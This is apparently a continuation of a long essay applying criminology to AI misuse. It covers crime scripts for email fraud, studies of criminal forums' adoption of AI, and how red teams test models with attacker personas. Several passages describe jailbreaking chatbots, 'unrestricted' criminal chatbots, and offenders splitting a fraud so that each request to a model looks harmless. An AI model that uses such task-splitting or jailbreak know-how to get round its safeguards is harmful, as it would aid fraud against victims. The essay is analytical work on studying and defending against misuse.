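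A refusal adds to the effort of using a model, and its effect depends on what else the offender can do. The experienced fraudster will go back to the old email after one refusal, whereas the one with poor English may try again, look for another model or give up. An attack success rate counts these refusals equally. To tell them apart, a red team would need to know each offender's current method, how much money and effort it takes, and how urgently the offender needs the money. The personas in PersonaTeaming and PCAP have plenty of biographical detail but were not built around these facts.

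Offenders weigh all of these benefits and drawbacks as they perceive them. The CREST review found that offenders judge risk partly from the experience of acquaintances and former accomplices, and that burglars, robbers and drug dealers get information about targets from other people. How far they trust a tip probably depends on how close they are to the person giving it. If they learn about tools in the same way, criminal use of AI will depend on a model's reputation as well as its capability. Offenders could ignore a useful model for months because nobody they trust has tried it, or waste money on a bad one with a good reputation. Experienced offenders may also be slower to change methods than newcomers, because a routine that has become automatic gives them little reason to look for a better one.

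The reasoning becomes circular if an analyst works out the time, expense and risk of each method only after seeing what offenders did, because any choice can then be made to look like the best one available. To avoid this, the analyst has to specify in advance which steps are currently slow, expensive or risky, and then check whether AI use is concentrated in those steps. One way to check is to look at posts on criminal forums, where offenders compare tools.

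### Impulse, anger and belief

Many crimes don't look like choices. Situational crime prevention, which grew up alongside the rational choice perspective, changes the immediate circumstances so that offending is harder, riskier or less rewarding. In a series of papers from 1996, the psychologist Richard Wortley argued that this approach assumes an offender who already wants to commit the crime or is at least tempted. In his view, circumstances can also create the wish to offend, before the offender weighs any risks or rewards. An open window may prompt a burglary, a boss may pressure an accountant to falsify the books, a belief that everybody cheats may make cheating seem acceptable, and crowding or noise may provoke an assault.

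In their 2003 reply, Cornish and Clarke conceded that the already motivated offender is a simplification, though they considered it good enough for practical prevention. They also expanded Clarke's list of preventive techniques from 16 to 25 to take account of Wortley's concerns. But they maintained that situations create the motive only in particular settings and for particular crimes and offenders. Both sides, they pointed out, agree that what the offender expects to gain or lose still affects whether the crime goes ahead, however the motive arose.

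That answer is reasonable for a fraud that takes days, but less convincing for an assault that takes seconds. The CREST review doesn't settle this because it excluded studies of entirely spontaneous crimes. Wortley's argument suggests a different kind of test for AI. A chatbot that agrees with an angry user that an ex-partner deserves to suffer might strengthen the motive without giving any practical help, and testing only for useful instructions would miss this.

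Ideological offenders raise a different difficulty, because they may welcome outcomes that a thief would avoid. Someone who attacks for a cause may want publicity, and may accept being caught or killed. The perspective can still apply if the analyst changes the list of rewards, since even a suicidal attacker has to select a target and a method, and would prefer one that works. But the analyst must then find out what the attacker values, which can't be inferred from studying burglars. CREST found no eligible studies of decision-making in terrorism, hate crime or murder. The prediction about AI adoption is therefore least secure for the most serious forms of misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, where the attacker might persist with a difficult method that any profit-seeking criminal would abandon.

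### Who takes part in the studies

Most of the studies CREST reviewed relied on prisoners, who had all been caught. The few studies that compared offenders in and out of prison found that the prisoners had thought less about risk. Research in prisons may therefore make offenders in general seem more careless than they are. Only nine studies checked offenders' accounts against other evidence, such as police records or interviews with accomplices.

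The St. Louis sample shows how many people a prison study can miss. Of the 105 burglars, 44 had no arrests for burglary, and another 35 had been arrested but never convicted of it. The 44 also committed burglaries more often than those with arrests. But a sample built on introductions is also biased toward people who know other burglars and are willing to talk to a researcher, and it probably misses loners who trust nobody.

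Samples with different faults agree on some points, which is the best reply to doubts about them. Free burglars in St. Louis and imprisoned ones in Britain both described heading for small, valuable things and getting out quickly. *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) reported that the presence of people in the neighbourhood put burglars off, based on a virtual-reality experiment with 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 students. This fits earlier interviews in which burglars, car thieves and shoplifters said that being seen by neighbours or staff deterred them.

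Findings that burglars agree on may not apply to people who misuse AI. Burglary accounted for 44% of the studies in the CREST review, fraud for 1% and cybercrime for none. A burglar can see whether a light is on in the house, while an online fraudster relies on different cues, works at a distance, often on many victims at once, and may never learn why an attempt failed. Offenders may well compare methods by effort, risk and reward across all these crimes, but the particular things they notice have to be studied again for each one.

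## How is a crime script written?

A crime script is a step-by-step account of the actions, decisions and resources that a type of crime requires. Criminologists write scripts because findings about one crime often don't hold for another, and because a general idea of how a crime works rarely shows where somebody could interrupt it. Derek Cornish, who helped found the rational choice perspective, proposed the method in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He observed that people who designed crime prevention tended to concentrate on a few points, such as how offenders choose a target, and knew less about what happened before and afterwards.

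### From restaurants to robberies

Cornish took the idea from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who were trying in the 1970s to make computers understand stories. Schank and Abelson argued that people follow a story by drawing on routines they already know. Their best-known example is the restaurant script: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay and leave. Someone who hears that a man ordered soup and left a tip will assume he ate the soup, even though nobody said so. The order matters because earlier steps make later ones possible.

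A script consists of scenes, such as ordering or paying, and each scene needs a cast, some props and a location. In the treasurer fraud, the cast includes the fraudster, the treasurer, the chairman whose name the fraudster uses, and perhaps the owner of the bank account that receives the money. The props include an email address and the bank account. The location is harder to specify, since the fraudster and the treasurer never meet.

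A "track" is a variant of a script. The restaurant script, for example, has a fast-food track in which customers pay before they eat. Cornish arranged crimes similarly, from general to specific: theft, robbery, robbery of a person, and mugging on the subway. Only the last is a track, and he thought it the safest level for planning prevention. For example, two young men may both take a car without permission, one to get home and the other to show off his driving. They will probably choose different kinds of car, and a measure that protects one kind may do little for the other.

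A waiter in a restaurant wants the meal to go smoothly, but a crime victim takes part unwillingly or unknowingly, and other people may be trying to stop the crime. Cornish therefore expected experienced offenders to have responses ready for foreseeable setbacks, and beginners to have much less detailed scripts.

Cornish adapted a general sequence of stages, called the "universal script", to help analysts cover a crime from beginning to end. Dehghanniri's *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts* reproduces one of Cornish's examples, the theft of a car for temporary use. The right-hand column below applies the same stages to the treasurer fraud.

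| Stage | Taking a car for transport | Treasurer fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Get tools and choose companions | Learn who the club's officers are; obtain an email address and a bank account |
| Entry to the setting | Go to a public car park | Write to the treasurer as the chairman |
| Finding or creating the right conditions | Reject cars with alarms and choose an older model | Get a reply that shows the treasurer believes it |
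| First practical steps | Get into the car | Ask for an urgent payment |
| Further practical steps | Start the engine | Answer questions and send account details |
| Main action | Drive away and use the car | Receive the payment |
| Aftermath | Abandon the car by the next day | Move the money to other accounts |
| Exit | None listed | Stop using the email address |

The stages fit the car theft better than the fraud. The thief's "entry" is walking into the car park, while the fraudster's could be the first email or the treasurer's first reply. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, complained that sorting actions into these abstract stages seemed to take more work than analysing the actions themselves. Other researchers had reduced the original eleven stages to four, which are easier to use but may hide some points where somebody could intervene.

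The general sequence is most useful as a checklist. When Cornish fitted existing research on car theft into it, he could see which information was missing. An analyst who only writes down what offenders mention has no way to notice a stage that all of them leave out.

A written list of steps can make a crime look more fixed than it is. Cornish illustrated this with "ringing", in which professional thieves steal a car, hide it, disguise it, advertise it and sell it. If each of these five scenes can go two ways, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible routes to the same result. Some combinations won't work, and offenders tend to settle on a few that do, but they can switch to others if somebody blocks the usual route. Ekblom and Gill pointed out that ten decisions with three options each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions. No analyst can write all of those down, so every script leaves out some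 alternatives.

### Building a script from cases

Crime scripts became popular before anyone had fully explained how to write one. Dehghanniri and Borrion found no publication that described all the activities involved, and Dehghanniri concluded in a thesis that many published scripts seemed to rest largely on intuition. The procedure below combines Cornish's advice with what later researchers have done.

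The analyst first chooses a narrow type of crime, because a broad legal category such as fraud may combine crimes that have little in common except the charge. Cornish recommended starting with one real incident and establishing in detail how the offender carried it out. The analyst then adds similar incidents and builds a track from what they have in common.

The next task is to collect evidence, and each source covers some scenes better than others. Police files tend to be detailed about whatever helps identify a suspect. Cornish cited officers who studied how thieves disguised stolen cars more closely than how they had obtained them. Victims can describe the messages they received but not the research that preceded them. Offenders know about preparation, though they may exaggerate their skill or forget steps that have become automatic. Posts on criminal forums may show what tools and services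 offenders look for, but a post about a method doesn't prove that its author used it.

Cornish suggested that interviewers let offenders describe a particular crime in their own words before asking about the parts they skipped. He also wanted accounts of failed and abandoned attempts. A fraudster who gave up after a treasurer suggested a phone call could tell an analyst more about the difficult parts of the crime than one whose victim paid at once.

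After gathering the evidence, the analyst puts the actions in order and records any people, skills, information, equipment, or earlier events that each one requires. There may be more than one way to carry out an action. For example, a fraudster might obtain a bank account by recruiting its owner, deceiving the owner, or taking over the account, and each option requires different skills and accomplices. Recording the requirement ("an account that can receive the money") separately from the usual way of meeting it helps the analyst anticipate a change of method.

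Finally, the analyst checks the script against cases that weren't used to write it. If these cases keep including a step the script doesn't list, the script is incomplete. If they keep following a different order, the analyst may have combined two tracks. This check also limits hindsight bias, since almost any sequence will fit the incidents it was based on.

### An email fraud in seven steps

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a crime script for business email compromise, the category that includes the treasurer fraud. The script has seven steps, and the first four are research, including finding an organisation, deciding whom to impersonate and thinking of a believable reason for a payment. The fraudster writes the message in the fifth step and sends it in the sixth, and the victim responds in the seventh.

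Talos used the script to argue that AI makes small organisations worth attacking. It reasoned that research used to take so much time that only a large payment could justify it. If a language model and some software can do the first four steps, a fraudster can research many small clubs with the effort of researching one large company. AI can then write a message to suit each club.

The argument is easier to assess as a sum. If p is the chance that a victim pays, V is the amount the fraudster keeps and c is the cost of an attempt, the attempt is profitable on average when

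p × V > c

Suppose that one treasurer in 50 would pay £1,600. An attempt then brings in £32 on average. If the research and writing take three hours, the fraudster earns less than £11 an hour, before paying anybody for the use of a bank account. If automation cuts the work to five minutes, that rises to £384 an hour, so small victims become profitable even though the emails are no better.

Talos's evidence that the economics of fraud have changed is much weaker than its reasoning. The script grew out of one attempted fraud on a small community sports club, which Cisco Talos had described in its April newsletter. The request used the right names and a believable amount, but the treasurer thought it read oddly and checked with the chair, as happened at the swimming club. Nothing in this account shows that the fraudster used AI. Talos inferred the change from the fact that someone had bothered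 to target such a small organisation.

But fraudsters were already targeting small sports clubs several years before ChatGPT, and researching a club may never have taken much effort if it published its officers' contact details. Large victims also still account for much of the money lost. The FBI's figures for 2025 imply an average loss of about $123,000 per complaint of business email compromise. There could still be many small frauds, because a few huge losses can raise the average and a club that loses £1,600 may not report it. To test Talos's claim, an analyst would need to know whether the share of small victims has grown since language models became widely available, and whether it has grown most where research used to be hardest.

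Moving the money could also limit the number of small frauds. A gang that replaces one theft of £160,000 with a hundred thefts of £1,600 must receive a hundred payments, and some of the accounts may fail. Automating the research doesn't remove this work. Talos describes laundering when it introduces the fraud but leaves it out of its seven-step script, which ends with the victim.

Talos makes clear that the script is imagined by introducing it with the words "We can imagine". An imagined script can be as speculative as an invented attacker. Its numbered steps may make it look more like a finding than the story of a yoga instructor does, but the numbers add no evidence. One advantage of the script over such a persona is that each step is a claim about the crime that an investigator could check.

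### Scripts that start from evidence

A better-supported script draws on cases from the Fraud Helpdesk, a Dutch non-profit that records financial crime. Dutch researchers took 300 cases from its records for 2016, 100 for each of three frauds against businesses. In a "CEO fraud", the offender impersonates a senior manager and asks an employee for a payment, much as in the treasurer fraud. In a "ghost invoice" fraud, the offender bills a company for something it never ordered. In a "fraudulent contract" fraud, the offender gets an employee to agree to something like an advertising subscription and then demands payment.

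| | CEO fraud | Fraudulent contract | Ghost invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual means of contact | Email (95%) | Telephone (88%) | Post (100%) |
| Research on the business | Extensive | Limited | Limited |
| Median amount requested | €91,147 | €361 | €175 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 11% | 8% | 7% |

These frauds have the same kind of victim and similar success rates, but a single script for "business fraud" would describe none of them well. A language model that researches companies and answers emails could save a CEO fraudster many hours, but it would save much less time for somebody who posts the same invoice to hundreds of firms.

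The Dutch records also show a pattern that a writer might not think to imagine. About 73% of the CEO frauds took place in summer, possibly because offenders expected the real boss to be on holiday and hard to reach. The records cover only one year, so a busy gang could have caused part of the peak. Still, a prevention team can check other years for the same pattern, which Talos's seven steps would have given it no reason to do.

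The Dutch evidence partly supports Talos's account of the crime's history. Firms with at least 100 employees made up 55% of the businesses that reported CEO fraud, but about 0.5% of all Dutch businesses. Large firms may be more likely to report an attempt, but probably not by enough to explain such a difference. But the ghost invoices show that fraudsters could make money from small businesses without AI, by doing little research, asking for less than €200 and sending many invoices.

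A script based on victims' reports also has a gap, because a company doesn't see how a fraudster selected it or studied its managers. The Dutch researchers could examine emails, dates and amounts, but they had to infer those first steps from what the fraudster seemed to know. Talos's argument about AI depends on the same steps, so its most important claim remains largely untested even with the better evidence. Records of what offenders ask AI models to do could fill part of this gap.

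Researchers on romance scams, in which the offender courts a victim online and then asks for money, have tried to rely less on any one type of source. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, built a crime script from a review of existing studies. A review can show which stages recur across many samples, but it can't correct a bias that all the samples share. Asyalı et al. (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, noted that earlier research on "pig butchering", a long-running mixture of romance and investment fraud, had relied mainly on victims' accounts and court documents. They turned to the manuals that scammers write for one another. These describe the preparation more directly than a victim can, but they record what their writers want scammers to do, which may differ from what a new recruit does.

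Comparing scripts can also show what one author has missed. In *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, Leclerc and Morgenthaler reviewed published scripts for different kinds of internet fraud and found three common elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting people who make the fraud possible, and using money mules, who pass stolen money through their accounts. Talos's script covers the first in detail but has no separate step for the other two.

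Moving the money can be complicated enough to need its own script. *A Crime Script Analysis of Pao Fen Operations* (2025) is about a form of money laundering in East and Southeast Asia that uses rapid transfers and relies heavily on personal bank accounts. Cornish allowed for this by treating complex crimes as scripts within scripts. An analyst of the treasurer fraud could start with a single line for "move the money" and expand it if the evidence suggested the whole crime depended on it.

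### How good is a script?

Hervé Borrion, a crime scientist at University College London, proposed twelve criteria for judging scripts in 2013. Dehghanniri lists them as typology, traceability, transparency, consistency, context, completeness, parsimony, precision, uncertainty, usability, ambiguity and accuracy. Some of them conflict. For example, completeness means including everything that significantly affects whether the crime happens and how much damage it does, while parsimony means omitting whatever is irrelevant to the people who will use the script. Adding the fraudster's choice of internet provider might make a script more complete, but a club treasurer would have no use for it.

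To tell an evidence-based script from an imagined one, readers most need to be able to trace each step to its source, whether that was a court file, an interview or the author's own reasoning. Atzeni and colleagues similarly recorded the evidence for each trait of their attacker personas. Talos's readers know how the script began, but they can't tell which of its steps the author observed in the attempt on the club.

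Even good evidence doesn't guarantee a good script. In one of Dehghanniri's studies, 21 people watched the same security video of an armed robbery and wrote scripts independently. Their steps fell into forty kinds of activity. The scripts generally covered the main stages, but some were much more complete than others. Since everyone had seen the same robbery, the differences must have come from the writers. The participants were describing a short event they could see, so analysts who reconstruct weeks of preparation from partial records could disagree even more.

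A second experiment tested whether a script's purpose affects its content. Participants watched thieves distract a man and steal his bank card. Dehghanniri told one group that the script's purpose concerned cash machines, told another that it concerned security cameras, and did not tell a third the purpose. Participants who knew the purpose tended to include details that seemed relevant to it and ignore others.

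Dehghanniri regards this as a reason to tell writers the purpose in advance, so that they produce what the users need. That is sensible when the users already know where to intervene, but riskier when they want the script to help them find out. An AI company that scripts a fraud to see what its chatbot might contribute will probably describe the fraudster's writing in detail and say little about the bank account. It could then overestimate how much of the crime depends on AI. One precaution would be to have someone write the whole script without being told that AI is the subject, and then mark the steps that AI could affect.

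Ekblom and Gill's more basic criticism was that researchers did not agree on what a script describes. It could be knowledge in an offender's head, a sequence an observer has seen many times, or an explanation of why the sequence works. They traced part of the confusion to the restaurant example. Abelson wanted to explain how people get through familiar situations with little thought, whereas crime researchers usually want to break a routine apart and find the decisions in it.

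They proposed separating "empirical" scripts, which describe recurring behaviour, from "explanatory" ones, which add the offender's goals and the causes of the behaviour. They also distinguished competence, what an offender is able to do, from performance, what the offender does on a particular occasion. The scammers' manuals are evidence about competence, while a record of a real conversation with a victim is evidence about performance. A chatbot may give a beginner some of an experienced fraudster's competence, but the beginner may still perform badly when a treasurer asks an unexpected question.

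Ekblom and Gill accepted that much of this might not immediately help people who work in prevention. Their idea of a "script clash" seems more practical. The treasurer has a script too, with steps for receiving a request, asking what it is for and deciding whether to pay. Whether the fraud succeeds depends on how the two scripts interact, so an analyst who writes down only the offender's actions will miss part of what determines the outcome.

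They also saw a use for personas. An analyst can take different types of offender through a finished script, each with particular motives, abilities and resources. A beginner with no bank account for the proceeds would get stuck at a different step from a gang with dozens. A persona's background then affects how the crime proceeds, whereas in the tests by Deng and colleagues it mainly changed the wording of the prompts.

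### Scripts, the kill chain and ATT&CK

Computer security specialists were dividing attacks into steps long before Talos wrote its script. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed one of the earliest models, the Cyber Kill Chain, which has seven steps in a fixed order. Talos considers it too rigid for many attacks. It also suits some crimes better than others, because several of its steps concern getting malicious software onto a computer and controlling it. A fraudster who persuades a treasurer to make an ordinary bank transfer may not need malicious software.

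MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they do it). ATT&CK doesn't show the order of events in a particular attack, so MITRE also offers Attack Flow, which links techniques in a diagram that can include branches and loops. Talos compares ATT&CK's entries to building blocks, Attack Flow to an engineer's blueprint, and a crime script to an artist's impression of the finished building.

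The comparison is fair to Talos's own script, which is meant to explain a fraud to people without technical training, but it understates what Cornish intended. He wanted enough detail to find the requirements of every scene, including those that involve no computer. An analyst can record in a script that a gang has to recruit somebody with a bank account, or that a treasurer is allowed to pay without a second signature, but neither fact has an obvious place in a catalogue of technical actions.

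Catalogues are better for comparing cases. Two investigators who assign the same ATT&CK entry to an action can count how often it occurs, and their colleagues can look up what the entry means. Dehghanniri's 21 volunteers had no shared vocabulary, so somebody had to sort their steps into categories before comparing them. Talos doesn't want scripts to replace ATT&CK, and recommends them mainly for explaining attacks to a wider audience. An investigator could also combine the two by writing the whole fraud as a script and attaching catalogue entries to the scenes that involve computers, such as breaking into the chairman's email account.

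## What do criminal forums show about the use of AI?

Victims and police see little of how offenders prepare a crime, but some offenders discuss it on online forums, where they swap methods, advertise services and compare tools. Their posts can help test the rational choice prediction that offenders will adopt AI mainly for steps that used to be slow or expensive.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is one of the first large studies of this kind. Its title names two possible futures. In "vibercrime", offenders use AI as an assistant, mainly for "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it), and crime stays organised much as before. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents do most of a gang's work, and a single offender can buy the whole operation as a package. The researchers found traces of both, but less disruption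 than either name suggests.

### Choosing what to read

The posts came from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge database of more than 100 million messages from forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept threads that began in or after November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, since one post containing the word "model" was enough to include a thread. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes the study as an analysis of 100 million posts, which is the size of the whole database.

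Two researchers closely read about 3,200 of these threads. They chose 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 after a program had grouped the threads by topic. The other 2,603 came from a language model, which took four days to sort the whole collection and flag discussions of vibe coding and "vibe hacking". About 80% of the flagged threads were relevant, but the model put almost all of them in the wrong category.

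The flagged threads were longer and more detailed than the others, but they would have been misleading on their own. They were overwhelmingly about vibe coding, which the researchers had told the model to look for. The other two samples contained uses of AI that were far more common and that the model had missed completely. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the model could largely find only what they already knew to ask for. Red teams that have a model invent attackers may face a similar problem, since that procedure has no way to introduce uses of AI that neither the testers nor the model has thought of.

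### Who gained from AI

Most forum users who reported that AI helped them write code could already write code. They used chatbots for routine parts of a program, or to ask about error messages they would once have typed into a search engine, and they knew enough to notice the chatbots' mistakes. Many of their success stories were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

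Beginners gained much less from AI. When the code failed, they couldn't tell which part was wrong or what to ask next. AI also added little because they could already do a good deal without it, using ready-made scripts that forum members sell or give away and that need little understanding. Unskilled attackers whom AI had turned into capable hackers were hard to find on these forums, though they are an obvious persona for a red team to invent.

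Chatbots built for crime attracted a lot of interest but satisfied very few customers. Sellers advertised them as free of safeguards and specially trained for hacking or fraud. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future and excitedly posted excerpts of conversations, but Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots to learn a skill or build a working tool. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Discussion of these products has declined since early 2024.

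Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, found a similar pattern on a different set of forums. They studied 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Some of the forums admit people only by invitation or after vetting. Fifty of the threads mentioned criminal AI products, 27 in total, but only six of the products came up more than twice. More threads, 61, were about mainstream tools, and ChatGPT appeared in 32 of those.

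Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had most clearly adopted AI in schemes that need a lot of cheap text or pictures. They used it to fill websites with articles that would attract advertising money, write e-books, and run social media accounts that pass for people. Each page or account earns very little, so the schemes are profitable only on a large scale, and some bring in a few hundred dollars a week. Romance fraudsters used AI to keep up conversations with more victims at once, or to make their approaches to a few victims more convincing. All of this still took a lot of human work, such as editing the text and hiding the automation from platforms.

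These results fit the rational choice prediction fairly well. Writing was the slow part of a spam business, and AI made it faster. Hacking scripts were already cheap and plentiful, so a model that could write more of them was little help to beginners.

But AI also reduced what some of these schemes could earn. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries gave people less reason to visit their pages. Romance fraudsters thought that potential victims had become more suspicious and that some were turning to chatbots for company instead. A few concluded that contact with a real person had become more valuable. Cisco Talos's argument that automation makes small sports clubs worth defrauding assumes that a treasurer is as likely to pay after everyone has received ten such emails as after the first. The experience of these fraudsters suggests that treasurers would become less likely to pay.

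The forums contain little about the treasurer fraud. Members discussed cloned voices and faked video in frauds against companies, but mostly in response to news reports. Hughes and colleagues think that the groups committing such frauds are more professional and don't use these forums.

### Why offenders hesitate

People don't always adopt a tool that works well. Dupont and colleagues used Everett Rogers's theory of how new ideas and technologies spread. In this theory, people first learn that an innovation exists, then form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and finally confirm or reverse their decision. Dupont and colleagues judged that offenders' use of AI in early 2025 was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small group of innovators trying it out and most others undecided.

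Forum members complained that AI wrote unreliable code and couldn't manage complex tasks. The sceptics included experts, since the researchers rated 32% of the conversations as highly expert. Members also doubted whether they could trust the providers. Users of mainstream chatbots worried that the companies kept records and cooperated with the police. Users of criminal chatbots worried that the seller was a fraudster, or had built in a way to take whatever they stole. Offenders can't rely on independent reviews or sue a supplier as a legitimate business can, so they often have only the word of strangers who are themselves practised at deception.

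These worries limit what a test of a model can predict. A red team's test of whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email does not show whether a fraudster would dare to ask for one. Attacker personas usually include a motive and a background but no fear of leaving a record, though the offenders in these threads thought about that risk a good deal.

Dupont and colleagues also found people selling AI services. Programmers on an open forum offered to set up models for customers who lacked the skill, and a seller on a vetted forum advertised an automated caller that would talk to victims in several languages. These advertisements don't show that the products work. Hughes and colleagues had looked for a market in AI services for running the logistics of cybercrime, such as managing servers or moving the proceeds, and found none. The two findings don't conflict because they concern different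 services.

The sample was small and heavily filtered. Flare Systems, a security company that employs Paquette, supplied the data, and its AI search tool returned 12,707 threads. Dupont and colleagues kept about one in 78. They excluded discussions of sexual images and automated cryptocurrency investment, so their sample underrepresents the low-level money-making where Hughes and colleagues found the most AI adoption.

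### From experiment to routine in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to 10 July 2026. The number of matching threads rose to 175,290, though some of the increase may come from newly collected data. They read 575 of these threads and found that from January 2026 forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Most used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs rather than anything specific to crime. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results.

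Forum members did not seem to be getting rich from using AI. Many announced that they had finished a program with AI and then complained that nobody would pay for it. Prices for coding work fell and freelance jobs became scarce. Some members combined fraud with low-paid manual work. When everyone can produce software faster, no one seller gains an advantage. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime could come through unemployment, if skilled programmers who lose their jobs turn to crime. Tests of a chatbot's answers could not detect such a change in who decides to offend.

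The sampling may have exaggerated the change. The language model picked 548 of the 575 threads, so at most 27 came only from the other two methods. The same kind of selection exaggerated vibe coding in the original study. But a separate count of product names also showed a rapid rise in threads about Claude in early 2026, so the change is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

The abstract of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* also changed. An earlier abstract, from the version accepted for a workshop on the economics of information security, ended by suggesting that even complaints about the "vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption. The later abstract says that AI is intensifying and enlarging an existing criminal industry, but not breaking it up.

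In 2026, the security company Sophos reported from its customers' incidents that AI-assisted deception had moved from experiment to regular use, while evidence of entirely new types of attack remained limited. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums and a 67% rise in talk about AI agents, according to the security company Bitsight. Hughes and colleagues had found some discussion of agents by July, but mostly for dull administrative jobs and running fake accounts. Their conclusion about agents may already be out of date, although the 67% rise may have started from a low level.

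### What laboratory tests predict

Much academic research on AI and cybercrime takes place in laboratories, where researchers get round a model's safeguards ("jailbreaking") and see what it will do. Hughes and colleagues call such work "a poor guide" to what offenders adopt, for three reasons. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that most forum members can't. A technique may also work without improving a criminal business, because it doesn't address the difficult part. And it may cost more than an older method that offenders already know. They compare such techniques to Rowhammer, a complicated attack on computer memory that researchers have demonstrated but criminals rarely use.

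The forum evidence supports this argument most strongly for beginners. A laboratory test could show that a jailbroken chatbot will write a hacking script for someone with no skills, but it wouldn't show that the same person could already download one.

But the argument is about adoption, and a developer may have other reasons to test, such as repairing a weakness before anyone exploits it or ruling out a rare but very serious crime. Forums are also an unreliable guide to future adoption. Someone who read them in the autumn of 2025 would have reported patchy use of AI for coding, yet within months it was routine. Testing the newest models in a laboratory might have given better warning of that change than reading many more threads.

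Safeguards seemed to affect what forum members attempted. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. A red team that needs only one success from hundreds of attempts will underestimate how much trouble this causes offenders.

### Where AI comes up in a fraud

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied which stages of fraud come up when offenders discuss AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a large forum on the anonymity network Tor. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and counted the messages that matched a list of AI-related terms.

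| Stage | Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, false refunds | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
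| All | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

The first three stages account for 1,064 of the 1,102 mentions, or 97%. (The paper's text gives 86%, which doesn't match its table.) The hacking community alone accounts for 62%, while execution and extraction together have eight mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has spread among the people who build up knowledge but has barely reached those who carry out the fraud and collect the money.

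The first three stages also account for 91% of all the messages, which makes the 97% less striking. Most of the difference between the early and later stages comes from the hacking community. Without it, AI comes up in 0.14% of messages in the other two early stages and 0.11% in the three later ones. AI does seem to come up unusually rarely in execution and extraction, where a rate of 0.14% would have produced about 25 mentions instead of eight. But the communities on forged documents mention AI as often as those on fraud methods.

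The community where a post appears is also an imperfect guide to the stage of crime it concerns. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to help deceive a bank might well ask in the hacking community, and the question would then count as preparation. Sundriyal and colleagues also suggest that investigators could use the early stages as a warning system, because AI was first mentioned in execution 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in extraction after 27 months. Those two stages had totals of three and five mentions, so chance could easily explain the delays.

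### Dividing the work

Dread gives better evidence on whether one offender carries out every stage. Of its 50,761 accounts in these communities, 71.6% took part in only one stage. Only 89 accounts posted in all three later stages and at least one of the early ones, although they wrote 6.8% of the messages. This is evidence against a persona who steals the data, forges the documents, deceives the bank and launders the money without help.

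The percentage is weaker evidence against that persona than it seems. Accounts active in fewer than three stages posted a median of two messages, too few to discuss six stages, and were active for a median of less than a day. People who reached the later stages were also less specialised than the average. Of the 2,065 accounts in the banking community, 1,156 (56%) had also posted in the communities on fraud methods.

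Sundriyal and colleagues argue that the later stages have separate populations, because they share fewer accounts than chance would produce. Their estimate of chance seems to ignore how large each community is. It predicts about 892 shared accounts for banking and laundering, and the same number for banking and hacking, although the hacking community has more than four times as many accounts as the laundering one. If people joined communities independently and in proportion to their size, banking and laundering would share about

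2,065 × 3,478 ÷ 50,761 ≈ 141

accounts. They actually share 259. This is a crude calculation, because busy users turn up everywhere, but it gives no support to the idea of separate populations.

The trade in criminal services is better evidence of a division of labour. Hughes and colleagues report that since the 2000s, sellers of criminal tools have increasingly rented out a complete service, including the labour, to customers with little technical skill. AI seems to be creating new specialists in that trade. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can use AI on others' behalf, including advertisements for prompt engineers. Some of these offers came from accounts already known for recruiting programmers and people skilled at deception.

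When offenders divide the work, each request to a model may reveal only a small part of the crime. Suppose that one person in the treasurer fraud collects the names of club officers, a second writes the emails and a third supplies the bank account. The writer may ask a chatbot only for a polite payment reminder and may know little about the rest. The request looks harmless, even though nobody split up the work to deceive a safeguard. A red team that gives every job to one persona could miss this. It would do better to write the script first, then ask who would use a model at each step and how much that person would need to reveal.

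### What the posts leave out

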